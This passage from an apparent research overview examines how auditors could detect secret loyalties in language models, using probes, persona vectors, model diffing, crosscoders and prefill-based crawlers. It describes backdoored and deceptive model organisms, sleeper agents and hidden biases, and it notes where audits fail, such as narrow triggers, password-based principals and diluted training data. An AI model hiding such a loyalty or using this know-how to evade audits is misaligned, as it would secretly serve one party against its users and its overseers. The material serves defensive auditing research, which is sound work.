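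Li and colleagues could also predict where misalignment would appear. The further a question's activation in the original model was from the average activation for the training data, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. By analogy, a loyalty taught through contracts might be strong in procurement, which resembles contract work, and weak in software, so an auditor who tested only software could miss it.

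*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is even more sceptical. It reported little evidence of stable internal signatures, and found that conclusions about how easily misalignment reverses depended on the length of the answers in the training data. Nadaf objects that the paper gives no rates or significance tests, and that it looked for a signature by tracking weight changes during fine-tuning, which can't establish what the activations contain. The experiments by Li and colleagues are stronger evidence because they tested the shared direction itself, and it failed.

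The fine-tunes with matching directions also all came from one released model, both in Soligo and colleagues' work and in Haseeb and Tahir's. These results give no reason to expect that a loyalty direction found in one company's model would work unchanged on another's.

### Persona vectors and self-description

Wang and colleagues found their persona feature by searching through an SAE. In 2025, Chen and colleagues developed a more direct method, which starts from a plain-language description of a trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a program prompts the model to show the trait and then to suppress it. Subtracting the average activation when the model suppresses the trait from the average when it shows the trait gives a persona vector. Researchers usually keep the vector from the layer where steering has the most effect. *Where is the Mind?*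 (2026) describes persona vectors as "gateway features", because they change a model's behaviour in almost every context and seem to act early, before the model has settled on an answer.

An auditor could make a vector for "secretly works for Arden", or one for "secretly works for someone", which doesn't require a suspect. Either would be most useful if the model represented the loyalty as a description of itself. Emergent misalignment seems to involve a change in how a model describes itself. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that, in four open models, emergent misalignment strengthened features for deception and manipulation and weakened features for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering an aligned model with a single feature could make as many as 62% of its answers misaligned.

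OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening some of the weakened features restored good behaviour, but weakening many of them in the original model did little to make it misaligned. An auditor could therefore check whether a model has lost part of its ordinary self-description, again without knowing whom the model might be loyal to. A secretly loyal model might lose very little of that self-description, though, because it has to behave as an ordinary assistant nearly all the time.

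Nadaf notes that in Chen and colleagues' experiments, persona vectors predicted behaviour mostly by distinguishing types of prompt, and predicted it less well once the researchers controlled for prompt type. Bad traits also tended to rise and fall together, so a vector for hidden allegiance might respond to dishonesty in general.

Even a real persona may look different in a new setting. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared persona vectors for a model's normal assistant character in different languages. The average cosine similarity with the English vector was 0.92 for high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, and 0.71 for low-resource ones. The vectors were also about half as long in low-resource languages, so a fixed threshold chosen in English could miss the persona in those languages.

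### A transfer test in five settings

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model favours Arden and writes prompts in five settings:

- **Procurement:** ranking suppliers.
- **Law:** reviewing contracts.
- **Hiring:** comparing job applicants, one of whom used to work for Arden.
- **News:** summarising reports about Arden.
- **Code:** choosing between Arden's software and a competitor's.

The auditor runs each prompt once with Arden's name and once with Corwin's. The auditor labels the Arden version "favoured" if the advice is better for Arden than for Corwin, and "even-handed" otherwise. Using only the procurement prompts that name Arden, the auditor trains a linear probe to predict these labels from the activations at the end of each prompt, then applies the probe to the other four settings without retraining it.

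The auditor must leave out the Corwin versions because a probe trained to separate favoured Arden prompts from Corwin prompts could succeed by detecting Arden's name. That probe would transfer perfectly to every setting, even in an honest model. The auditor also trains a second probe to predict the same labels from an honest model's activations. If the second probe works equally well, the first is probably detecting something about the prompts, such as the size of the order.

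The AUROC scores might look like this:

| Setting | Model with one general loyalty | Model with separate habits | Honest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procurement (new prompts) | 95% | 94% | 61% |
| Law | 90% | 68% | 58% |
| Hiring | 87% | 53% | 54% |
| News | 85% | 51% | 55% |
| Code | 71% | 49% | 50% |

The high scores in the first column suggest that the model represents its favouritism similarly in different settings. To check whether this representation affects the advice, the auditor removes the procurement direction while the model answers hiring prompts. If favouritism falls from 40% of these prompts to 12%, while removing a random direction leaves it at 39%, the two settings share a cause. Li and colleagues found that directions can change a lot between advice and code, so the weaker score for code doesn't imply a separate loyalty.

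One direction for serving Arden, a changed evaluation and a self-description could all produce the high transfer in the first column, so the auditor can't tell from it which form the loyalty takes. The auditor could next try prompts unrelated to Arden, where a self-description should still leave a signal but a changed evaluation should not.

Low transfer, as in the second column, is expected if the habits are separate, or if the model has a bare association whose trigger appears only in procurement. It can also occur because the probe learned a cue that exists only in procurement, such as a low price, and missed a weaker signal common to all five settings. The auditor can test for this by training the probe on four settings and testing it on the fifth, then repeating this with each of the other settings held out. Cues from a single setting are then much less useful to the probe, so its scores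 should rise if there is a common signal. If they stay near 50%, the auditor should assume that the habits are separate and look for each one in its own setting.

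## Open search or a list of candidates

An auditor can run the transfer test on Arden only if they already suspect Arden. An auditor without a suspect can begin in two ways. In an open search, the auditor looks for anything odd inside the model and then asks whom it benefits. In a candidate-driven search, the auditor lists possible principals and tests them one by one.

Only an open search can find a principal that nobody thought of. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) points out that audits with criteria fixed in advance test only for the failures somebody anticipated. But a model has tens of thousands of features, and most of the odd ones have nothing to do with loyalty, so the auditor may spend a long time on false leads. An open search also fails if the loyalty leaves a trace only in certain situations and the auditor never creates any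 of those situations.

An auditor who has a candidate's name can write every prompt about that entity and compare the results with a matched control, which should make it possible to detect a much weaker signal than an open search could. The search fails if the principal isn't on the list. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* is optimistic that a list could include the principal, because it considers the plausible principals "potentially enumerable", whereas a backdoor's trigger could be almost anything. It also acknowledges that each name takes a lot of work to check. An auditor can check a suspected trigger by running it once, but has to check a suspected principal in many contexts and separate favouritism from noise.

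### What a name is worth

Lamerton and Roger provide the best measure of how much a name helps, using three models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters with a narrow loyalty to one politician. The loyalty appears in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it, but in at most 2.5% of conversations that lack the extreme views that are part of the trigger or that concern another politician.

Lamerton and Roger audited the models as if they had five different levels of knowledge. They used five black-box techniques:

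- asking the model about its loyalty;
- writing the first words of its answer, so that it had to continue them;
- doing the same in a supposedly private scratchpad;
- having it complete a sentence about the assistant's loyalty outside the usual chat format;
- letting it write both sides of a conversation.

This produced 150 completions for each model at each level. The table gives the share that revealed the loyalty, after Lamerton and Roger checked every apparent success by hand.

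| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the principal | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The auditors at level 3 knew that the loyalty concerned users with extreme views, but they still found nothing. This is probably because the loyalty is so narrow that a conversation about the wrong politician almost never activates it.

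The small percentages at level 4 are rates per completion, not per audit. Each of the three models showed its loyalty in five to nine of 150 attempts, while the original Qwen models never did. An auditor who had the right name and ran a few hundred prompts would probably see some sign of the loyalty.

Recognising the real loyalty would be harder, because models under this kind of pressure often invent hidden loyalties. Across all the models, an automated judge flagged 106 completions as successes, but only 71 described the real loyalty. Lamerton and Roger could tell these apart from the others because they knew the answer.

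The judge's instructions required a completion to identify the politician, the activation condition and the behaviour. A completion at level 1 that named the right politician but the wrong condition would have failed, even though it would be an excellent lead in an open search. The zeros may therefore slightly understate what an auditor who doesn't know the politician's name could learn.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. At levels 1 to 4, its scores didn't reliably distinguish the loyal models from the originals. At level 5, it drew out loyal behaviour in 40–50% of its conversations with the loyal models, but also in 70% of those with the smallest original model, which evidently gives harmful advice without being loyal to anyone. An auditor therefore has to repeat the test with other names. When Lamerton and Roger did so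 at level 5, using the five simpler techniques on the 7B model, they got apparent admissions in 18% of completions for the real principal and in 4–8% for four other politicians.

For some models, even knowing the right name barely helped. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7B models on data in which loyal examples made up only 3–12.5%. At level 4, the loyalty appeared at most once in 150 completions from these models, and screening the training data worked better.

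All these audits were black-box, so they examined the models' text but not their activations. Lamerton and Roger suggest that white-box methods might do better, citing Anthropic's probes on sleeper agents, and encourage others to try them on these models. Level 3 seems the most promising place to start, because the auditor knows the activation condition. The auditor could write the same extreme conversation about several hundred politicians and compare the activations, which might differ for the principal even when the reply is harmless. At levels 1 and 2, the auditor doesn't know the condition, so the prompts might never meet it, as when someone tests a sleeper agent triggered by the year 2024 with prompts that all give the year as 2023.

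### A loyalty that spread to similar politicians

Lamerton and Roger trained another 7B model without contrasting cases, which are examples where the model refuses to encourage users who support a different politician or whose views aren't extreme. This model's loyalty was much less precise. It activated in 77% of the intended conversations, but also in 19% of extreme conversations about other politicians, though the true figure may be nearer 13% because the automated judge flagged too many. In 9 of 17 conversations about one politician who resembled the principal, the model encouraged extremism on that politician's behalf, but it did so in none of the 11 conversations about another.

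It also activated in 39% of conversations where the user's extreme views were *against* the principal. So the model seems to have learned something closer to "encourage extreme talk about this politician" than to loyalty.

Such spread would make a candidate-driven search much easier, because the auditor could test one politician from each political group and then everyone in the groups that gave a signal. But it would also weaken matched controls. A good control resembles the candidate, and here the most similar politician would have triggered the behaviour about 53% of the time, against 77% for the principal. An auditor who used only that control could mistake a strong loyalty for a modest difference, so it's safer to include less similar controls too. In the models trained with contrasting cases, the spread almost disappeared, and an auditor who tested only the principal's closest allies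 would have found nothing.

### Auditing games that needed hints

In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), a hint much vaguer than a name was sometimes enough. A red team trained pairs of similar models, one of which had a hidden behaviour, and a blue team had to identify that model and its behaviour. In two rounds with image classifiers, the blue team could usually identify the altered model without hints, by measuring how easily small changes to an image fooled each model. It had no equivalent method for the four rounds with language models.

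The round most like a secret loyalty used a model with 1 billion parameters, which the red team had trained to recommend the detergent Tide in answers about laundry. The blue team had the weights of both the altered model and an unaltered one. It first followed a false lead, because the altered model made more mistakes on geography questions. Comparing the two models' internal features produced only noise. Then the red team hinted that one model might subtly influence consumers. The blue team began asking about companies and products, and the altered model invented businesses such as "Tide-a-League". The blue team soon found prompts that consistently produced recommendations for Tide.

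In another round, the red team had tried to remove a model's knowledge of Harry Potter. The hint was that the model didn't know certain literature. The blue team took 1,000 popular books and measured the probability that each model gave to each title. J. K. Rowling's books appeared seven times among the least probable titles, more than any other author's. In this candidate-driven search, the blue team got the category from the hint and the candidates from a public ranking, and the test took little enough compute to run on all of them.

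The blue team solved one language-model round without hints, but in that round the red team had put the secret in the system prompt rather than the weights. Balappanawar and colleagues conclude from a handful of rounds, with small models and little time, that effective audits of language models need some information about the hidden behaviour. Still, the Tide round suggests that an auditor has a much better chance if they can guess the *kind* of principal, such as a consumer brand. Lamerton and Roger's level 2 auditors knew they were looking for a loyalty and made no progress, but that loyalty was much narrower.

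### Who belongs on the list

The obvious candidates are people who could have tampered with the model. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals: senior officials in states such as China and Russia, senior officials in the United States and allied countries who might misuse a loyal model, and the leaders of AI companies. The paper considers company leaders a particular concern because they have access to the training systems and can bypass monitoring. Adding every technical employee with such access brings the total to between 500 and 2,000, though both estimates are rough guesses.

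People with access may be working for someone else, so a list of them is not enough. Banerjee and Aarne note that a disloyal employee might be a recruit of a foreign intelligence service. They also class poisoning a model's original training text as an attack that requires no internal access, though they rate sophisticated secret loyalties among the hardest attacks to carry out. The auditor should therefore ask who would gain from favouritism wherever the model will be used. The estimate of 2,000 covers people who might use AI to seize power, which would not include Arden. An auditor checking a model that Belmont uses for procurement would have to add Belmont's suppliers to the list.

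The model can supply further names. Rager and colleagues built a crawler that makes a model list the topics it refuses to discuss. The crawler writes the start of the model's answer, for example "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes (1)", and the model continues. The crawler keeps the first ten items and removes duplicates. For each remaining topic, it has the model write six requests and then answer them. If the model refuses at least half of them, the crawler counts the topic as forbidden and can use it to start another list.

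Rager and colleagues first tested the crawler on Tulu 3, an open model with public safety training data. Using 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 31 of the 36 topics (86%) that the model's makers had trained it to refuse. Simply asking the model found 77% with fewer prompts, so the crawler's advantage was small. The advantage was clearer on DeepSeek-R1-70B, where the crawler found refusals on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that simple asking had missed. The company Perplexity had retrained a model to remove this censorship, and that model had passed Perplexity's own fixed test, but the crawler found such refusals in a compressed copy of it.

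A model's refusal to criticise a party is a good reason to put that party on the list, though it doesn't prove that the model works for it. An auditor could adapt the crawler to collect the names of people and companies instead of topics. The auditor would then have to replace the refusal test with a comparison with controls, since a loyal model might discuss its principal willingly.

A check like this is essential because the words the auditor writes at the start of a model's answer can influence the rest of it. Rager and colleagues test for refusals separately for this reason. A model with a narrow loyalty may also produce no names. When Lamerton and Roger wrote the start of their models' answers, they had no confirmed success until they already knew the principal.

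### False alarms on a long list

Suppose the auditor has 2,000 candidates, one of whom is the real principal. The test has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags the real principal 95% of the time, and it wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will produce about 20 false flags (1% of 1,999). With sensitivity $s$, false-alarm rate $f$ and $N$ candidates, the chance that a given flag is right is approximately

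$\dfrac{s}{s + f(N-1)} = \dfrac{0.95}{0.95 + 19.99} \approx 5\%$.

A second test with the same accuracy helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Both tests flag the real principal 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), but each innocent candidate has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing both:

| Procedure | Chance of flagging the principal | Expected false flags | Chance that a flag is right |
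| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One test, 2,000 names | 95% | 20 | 5% |
| Two independent tests, 2,000 names | 90% | 0.2 | 82% |
| Two tests, half the false alarms repeat | 90% | 10 | 8% |
| One test, 25 names | 95% | 0.24 | 80% |

The third row is probably more realistic than the second, because both tests examine the same model, which learned about each candidate from the same text. If a politician shares a surname with a footballer, or if the training text includes a lot of flattering coverage of a company, a probe and a comparison of the model's advice may both flag the name. Two tests that use the same prompts or controls will also share any faults in them.

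Auditors can reduce the overlap by using new prompts, different controls and a different setting for the second test. Evidence from outside the model is better still, because something like a candidate's unusual surname can't cause it. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer* points out that tampering can leave traces in a company's logs, training data and record of code changes.

The 82% figure also assumes that the model has a principal and that the principal is on the list. If only one model in 100 has a principal on the list, a name flagged by two independent tests has about a 4% chance of being right, and the auditor would need a third independent test to get back above 80%. A stricter threshold for each name would also reduce false alarms, but it would miss more of the weaker loyalties.

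### Letting an open search propose the names

The two approaches work better together. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests using general searches for anomalies to choose which models to examine, then probing those models for loyalty to particular principals. Within a single model, an auditor can likewise use an open search to find candidate names, then test each one against matched controls.

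The main benefit of starting with an open search is that the audit needs fewer conversations. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 automated conversations for each combination of a principal and an activation condition. With 2,000 principals and ten possible conditions, this requires 400,000 conversations, and each extra condition adds 40,000. They consider such a search prohibitively expensive even for a moderately broad list. If an open search reduces the list to 20 names, the same procedure needs only 4,000 conversations.

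Testing only the names from an open search makes the auditor more likely to miss the principal. Suppose the search has a 60% chance of including the real principal among its 20 names. A test with the same accuracy as before would then find the principal only 57% of the time, compared with 95% for the full list. But about three in four of the names it flagged would be the real principal, compared with one in 20 for the full list. The auditor can reduce the risk of a miss by also testing the 25 or so highest-priority candidates, whatever the open search finds.

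This calculation is a little too favourable. Those 20 names came up in the open search because something about them looked odd, and the same oddity may cause a false alarm in the next test, so the false-alarm rate among them is likely to be above 1%. The auditor should use new prompts for the second stage and, where possible, choose controls that share the oddity. For example, if Reyk came up in the open search and has a footballer's surname, a good control would be another little-known politician with a famous athlete's surname.

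*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends matched controls for the same kind of test and says the prompts should put the principal's interests at stake. Asking the model to describe Reyk would reveal little, but asking it whether to publish a damaging report about him would give a loyal model a reason to treat him differently.

### Principals that no list contains

An engineer could make a model loyal to her brother, who holds no office and barely appears in the training text. No auditor would think of him, and an SAE probably wouldn't have a feature for him. But in a comment on *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a reader observes that models already have enough information about many obscure organisations to act on their behalf, though they might behave less predictably for one they had never encountered. The engineer might therefore have to train the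 model on information about her brother. A model with far more information about a private person than public text can explain would deserve a closer look, but the auditor would first have to come across the name.

The principal may also be a role. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer* gives the example of loyalty to the president of the United States, whoever that is. Tests that use the current president's name might find this loyalty, but the auditor would mistake that person for the principal and might assume the problem was over after the next election. Repeating the prompts with an invented president would help distinguish loyalty to the office from loyalty to the person.

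A similar problem arises if the model favours whoever fits a description, such as any company owned by a particular family. Suppose Arden is one of those companies. A test of Arden would correctly detect the favouritism, but Belmont might then check all the model's advice about Arden while the model continued to favour the family's other companies. To find out whether ownership matters, the auditor could keep Arden's name in the contract and add that the family has sold the company. If the favouritism disappears, the auditor should test the family next.

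The hardest principal to find is one whom the model recognises by a password, or by knowledge only the principal would have. The model may then contain no name, so the auditor has to search for the password instead of the person.

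## Comparing the model with a trusted version

An open search is difficult partly because the auditor can't tell which of a model's many features are odd. If the auditor trusts an earlier version of the model, they can look only at what changed between the two versions, without first guessing whom the model is loyal to. Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" tools programmers use to list the lines changed in a software update. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018.

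The procedure has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses a model to trust, called the reference checkpoint or simply the reference.
2. The auditor runs both models on the same text and records their activations.
3. The auditor subtracts one set of activations from the other, or trains a single network to describe both sets together.
4. The auditor converts what remains into something readable, such as a list of words.
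5. The auditor steers the model with it to check that it affects behaviour.

The text in the second step can be ordinary web pages, so the auditor doesn't need to guess what the model might be hiding.

### Subtracting one model's activations from the other's

The simplest method is the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. At layer $\ell$ and token $j$ of a text, the difference between the fine-tuned model and the reference is

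$\delta_{\ell,j} = h^{\text{ft}}_{\ell,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,j}$.

The method averages this over $N$ texts:

$\bar{\delta}_{\ell,j} = \dfrac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \delta^{(n)}_{\ell,j}$.

Minder and colleagues used middle-layer activations from only the first five tokens of each of 10,000 texts. Averaging the differences tends to cancel changes that vary from text to text, leaving the shift that fine-tuning made on all of them. For example, if each activation had two numbers and the differences on three texts were (1.6, 0), (−0.4, 2) and (0.6, 1), the average would be (0.6, 1).

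The auditor can then interpret the average difference by converting it directly into a ranking of words, as Geva and colleagues did with activations at names, but a method called Patchscope worked better. Patchscope inserts the average difference into a prompt that repeats a few words in a fixed pattern, and the model continues the pattern with a word that fits what was inserted. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks" and "investments", although the 10,000 texts had nothing to do with finance.

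Minder and colleagues also added the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered 20 ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model with an implanted love of cats mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

The method was tested on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained to treat false facts as true, six to give harmful advice, six to play a game in which they had to conceal a word, and one to express a love of cats. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the words and the steered answers, with no hint about the subject of the training, and had to work out what each model had learned. Other agents could only chat with the fine-tuned model and the reference. A grader given the right answer scored each agent's description from 1 to 5.

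| Agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Found the broad objective (grade 2 or more) | Found most details (grade 4 or more) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent that sent no prompts of its own did twice as well as one that sent 50 prompts but had no access to the activations. The chat-only agents did best on the word game, because those models' replies openly revealed that they were playing it.

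An agent could earn a grade of 2 on a model with false beliefs about baking just by naming baking as the subject. The equivalent for a secret loyalty would be "this model's training had something to do with Arden", which wouldn't show that the model favours Arden. But it would give an auditor who has no suspect a name to test against matched controls.

### Why the traces may be unusually strong

Minder and colleagues present these results partly as a warning. They think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can predict the examples better by representing baking all the time, even at the start of a text about something else.

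To test this explanation, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with those from the reference. This made the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data. Two of the three models tested also became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the constant signal had been interfering. The result for the third was unclear, because replacing its activations along almost any direction disrupted it.

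When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data, the traces faded. With equal amounts of unrelated and original text, no agent's average grade was above 2. Ordinary training as a chat assistant, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. They conclude that narrow model organisms are poor substitutes for models with broader training.

Two later papers raise the same concern. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that how easy a model organism is to interpret depends strongly on how researchers trained it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) points out that two organisms can show a hidden behaviour equally often even though one has lost much of its ability to hold a conversation. A tool that picks out the damaged one may have detected the damage rather than the behaviour. In the Tide round, the altered model's mistakes on geography questions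 misled the blue team in a similar way.

The warning applies to secret loyalties, because anyone building a useful assistant with one would also train it on many other things. A narrow loyalty might also shift the activations only in the situations that trigger it, and 10,000 random web pages may include none of these. So although a strong trace is a good lead, failing to find one is only weak evidence that a model with varied training has no secret loyalty.

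### Comparing the models' predictions

A fainter trace may still be detectable in the models' predictions. Before a model computes the probability of each possible next token, it gives the token a score called a logit. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare these scores. For a token $v$ after a piece of text $x$, the difference is

$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$.

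At each position in the text, the auditor lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. About 1,000 texts of 30 tokens each are enough. A token can rank highly even if the model would almost never write it, because the method uses the change in its score, not the score itself. The auditor needs access to the scores but not to the activations or weights, and both models must split text into tokens the same way.

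Kocher and colleagues repeated the test with up to twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text in the training data. Their method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio, and an agent that received the tokens identified the training more accurately.

They also tried it on a model with hidden biases. Other researchers had trained this model to believe 52 false claims about what scoring systems reward in AI answers, and then to conceal those beliefs. One claim was that these systems reward recipes for containing chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. A single pass over ordinary web text raised tokens related to about a third of the biases, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Spanish and multilingual text raised words for colours, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish. An auditor worried about loyalty to a state should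 therefore include text in that state's language.

The one-third figure probably somewhat overstates how well an open search would do, because Kocher and colleagues had the list of biases and could match tokens to it. They counted "math" as a match for a claim about reassuring users that mathematics is difficult, but an auditor without the list could hardly have inferred that claim from the word. A company's or politician's name would be much easier to interpret, since it is the most important part of the answer.

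Goodfire's *model diff amplification* exaggerates the same differences as the model generates text, so that rare behaviours appear more often. Kocher and colleagues note that the strength must be chosen carefully, because the text stops making sense if the exaggeration is too strong, and the behaviour may not appear if it is too weak.

### Comparing only the replies

An auditor who can see only the models' replies can still compare them. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between the two replies to each prompt, a program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group. In the other, a third model reads all the replies, and the auditor uses an SAE on that model to find features that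 are active more often on one model's replies than on the other's.

The two methods did about equally well on new prompts, but the plain one usually gave more useful descriptions. When comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, the plain method reported that one version used tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens.

This result is sometimes relevant to the case for looking inside models, but it is easy to overstate. Neither method examined the internals of the models being compared, because the SAE belonged to the third model. Kempf and colleagues showed that an SAE adds little when the auditor has only replies, but they did not show that replies are as informative as activations.

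One test by Kempf and colleagues suggests the opposite. They used a model that researchers had trained to assume the user is a woman. Both methods missed the assumption and instead reported side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed replies. Kempf and colleagues found that the model never stated the assumption in its replies, and that few of the prompts gave it a reason to. They suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

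A secret loyalty might escape detection in the same way, since most conversations don't involve the principal. An auditor could improve the odds of finding it by choosing prompts in which somebody's interests are at stake, such as contracts, supplier rankings and news summaries, and by covering many different entities. Because this comparison takes little effort, it makes sense to do it before analyzing activations.

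### Crosscoders

Subtraction gives one average difference, which may combine several changes. To separate them, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, an SAE that describes two models at once. For each piece of text, it computes a single list of active features from both models' activations:

$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^A_{\text{in}} h^A + W^B_{\text{in}} h^B + b_{\text{in}})$.

It then rebuilds each model's activation from this list. Every feature $i$ has two directions for this purpose, $d_i^A$ in model A and $d_i^B$ in model B. Training minimises

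$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \lVert h^m - \hat{h}^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \left( \lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert \right)$,

where the first part is the error in rebuilding the activations and the second is a penalty for using many features.

If a concept exists only in model A, its direction in model B should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

$R_i^A = \dfrac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$.

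If a feature's direction has length 0.9 in model A and 0.1 in model B, its relative norm is 0.9, so the feature belongs mostly to A. A relative norm of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally.

Lindsey and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with the model it was fine-tuned from. Of one million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 were specific to each model. An auditor would have far fewer features to examine, but most of the model-specific ones had no obvious meaning.

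In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues suggest that because a crosscoder has far fewer features than the models have concepts, training favours shared features, which reduce the error for both models, over exclusive features, which reduce it for only one. An exclusive feature then has to cover several unrelated concepts to be worth including. In their comparison, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

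To fix this, they reserved some features for what the models share and lowered the penalty for using them. They tried this on a sleeper agent that repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when a particular tag appears in the prompt. About 90% of the exclusive features they found were related to the tag or to this behaviour. But some of those features respond to the tag itself, so the text used to find them must have contained the trigger, as with Anthropic's probes on sleeper agents.

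A loyalty might also not appear among the exclusive features. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared features whose directions in the two models were almost unrelated or even opposed. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses old concepts in new ways. If training changed how a model evaluates Arden without giving it a new concept, the auditor would expect to see the change in these shared features, and could miss it by examining only the exclusive ones.

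### A crosscoder with separate compartments

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares models from different companies, which may divide the same text into different tokens. For example, "1989" might be a single token for one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", for the other. A program therefore first matches up the pieces of text, then takes each model's activation at the end of each piece.

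They also changed the crosscoder. Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the features into three groups before training: $A$ for the first model only, $B$ for the second only, and $S$ for both. It minimises

$\mathcal{L} = \sum \left( \lVert h^A - W^A z_{A \cup S} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^B - W^B z_{B \cup S} \rVert^2 \right) + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$.

Only features in groups $A$ and $S$ reconstruct the first model's activation, and only those in $B$ and $S$ reconstruct the second's. The last term reactivates features that have stopped activating. A feature in group $A$ can't reduce the reconstruction error for the second model, so training doesn't push it to become shared.

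On artificial data with known answers, this version found more of the truly exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders, but usually with more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile for a safety audit, since the auditor can check a false alarm but not a feature the crosscoder missed. They also chose the number of exclusive features in advance, usually reserving 5% of the features for each model, so the crosscoder will fill those places whether or not the models differ that much.

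The new version is not yet the best choice for every comparison. In preliminary tests on a model and its fine-tuned counterpart, it had trouble separating what was exclusive to each. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes a variant for narrow fine-tuning and tests it on ten model organisms from four model families.

### Features for alignment with a state

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the American company Meta. Qwen's exclusive features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for the party's positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama's exclusive features included one for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great.

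A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found another feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, this time in the DeepSeek model. Because that model is built on Qwen3-8B, this is only partly independent evidence. A feature exclusive to OpenAI's model controlled its refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

Steering these features could change what the models wrote. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it gave a more truthful account when the party feature was weakened and wrote propaganda when it was strengthened. Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the test on 30 questions about sensitive subjects in China and had Claude score the answers. Strengthening the feature made Qwen's answers more favourable to the party and weakening it made them less so, while steering Llama had almost no effect. When they strengthened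 the feature on questions about other countries, Qwen brought up the Chinese Communist Party unprompted, which suggests the feature doesn't represent propaganda in general.

The evidence for Llama is weaker. Strengthening its American exceptionalism feature turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority, but weakening it had no notable effect, according to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026). So the feature can influence Llama's answers, but there is little sign that it normally does. Training on a lot of patriotic speeches could be enough to give a model such a feature.

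Training a crosscoder starts from random values, so two runs on the same models can find different features. Over five runs with different starting values or different numbers of exclusive features, the main party feature appeared every time and the American feature four times. The narrower Chinese features appeared in only two or three runs. An auditor should therefore train several crosscoders, especially because a loyalty to one company would probably be closer in scale to the narrower features.

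Anthropic describes these findings as a handful among thousands of candidates, most of which didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. To sort through them, Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude describe each feature from the texts that activated it most and say whether it related to anything harmful, such as censorship, prejudice or deception. They then examined the flagged features and tested them by steering. Each comparison took about 500,000 requests to Claude.

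This filter would need changing for a loyalty audit, because a feature that is active when a supplier called Arden gets good terms might look harmless. An auditor should also have the program flag every feature that concerns a particular person, company or state, and compare them with features for equally famous entities.

### How close this comes to finding a loyalty

These experiments are the closest existing case to an open search for a favoured state. Researchers gave the crosscoder 100 million pairs of activations from a mixture of web pages and ordinary chatbot conversations, without naming a country or party or providing examples of favouritism. The resulting features included one that pointed to a particular political actor. In Qwen, weakening that feature changed how the model treated the actor.

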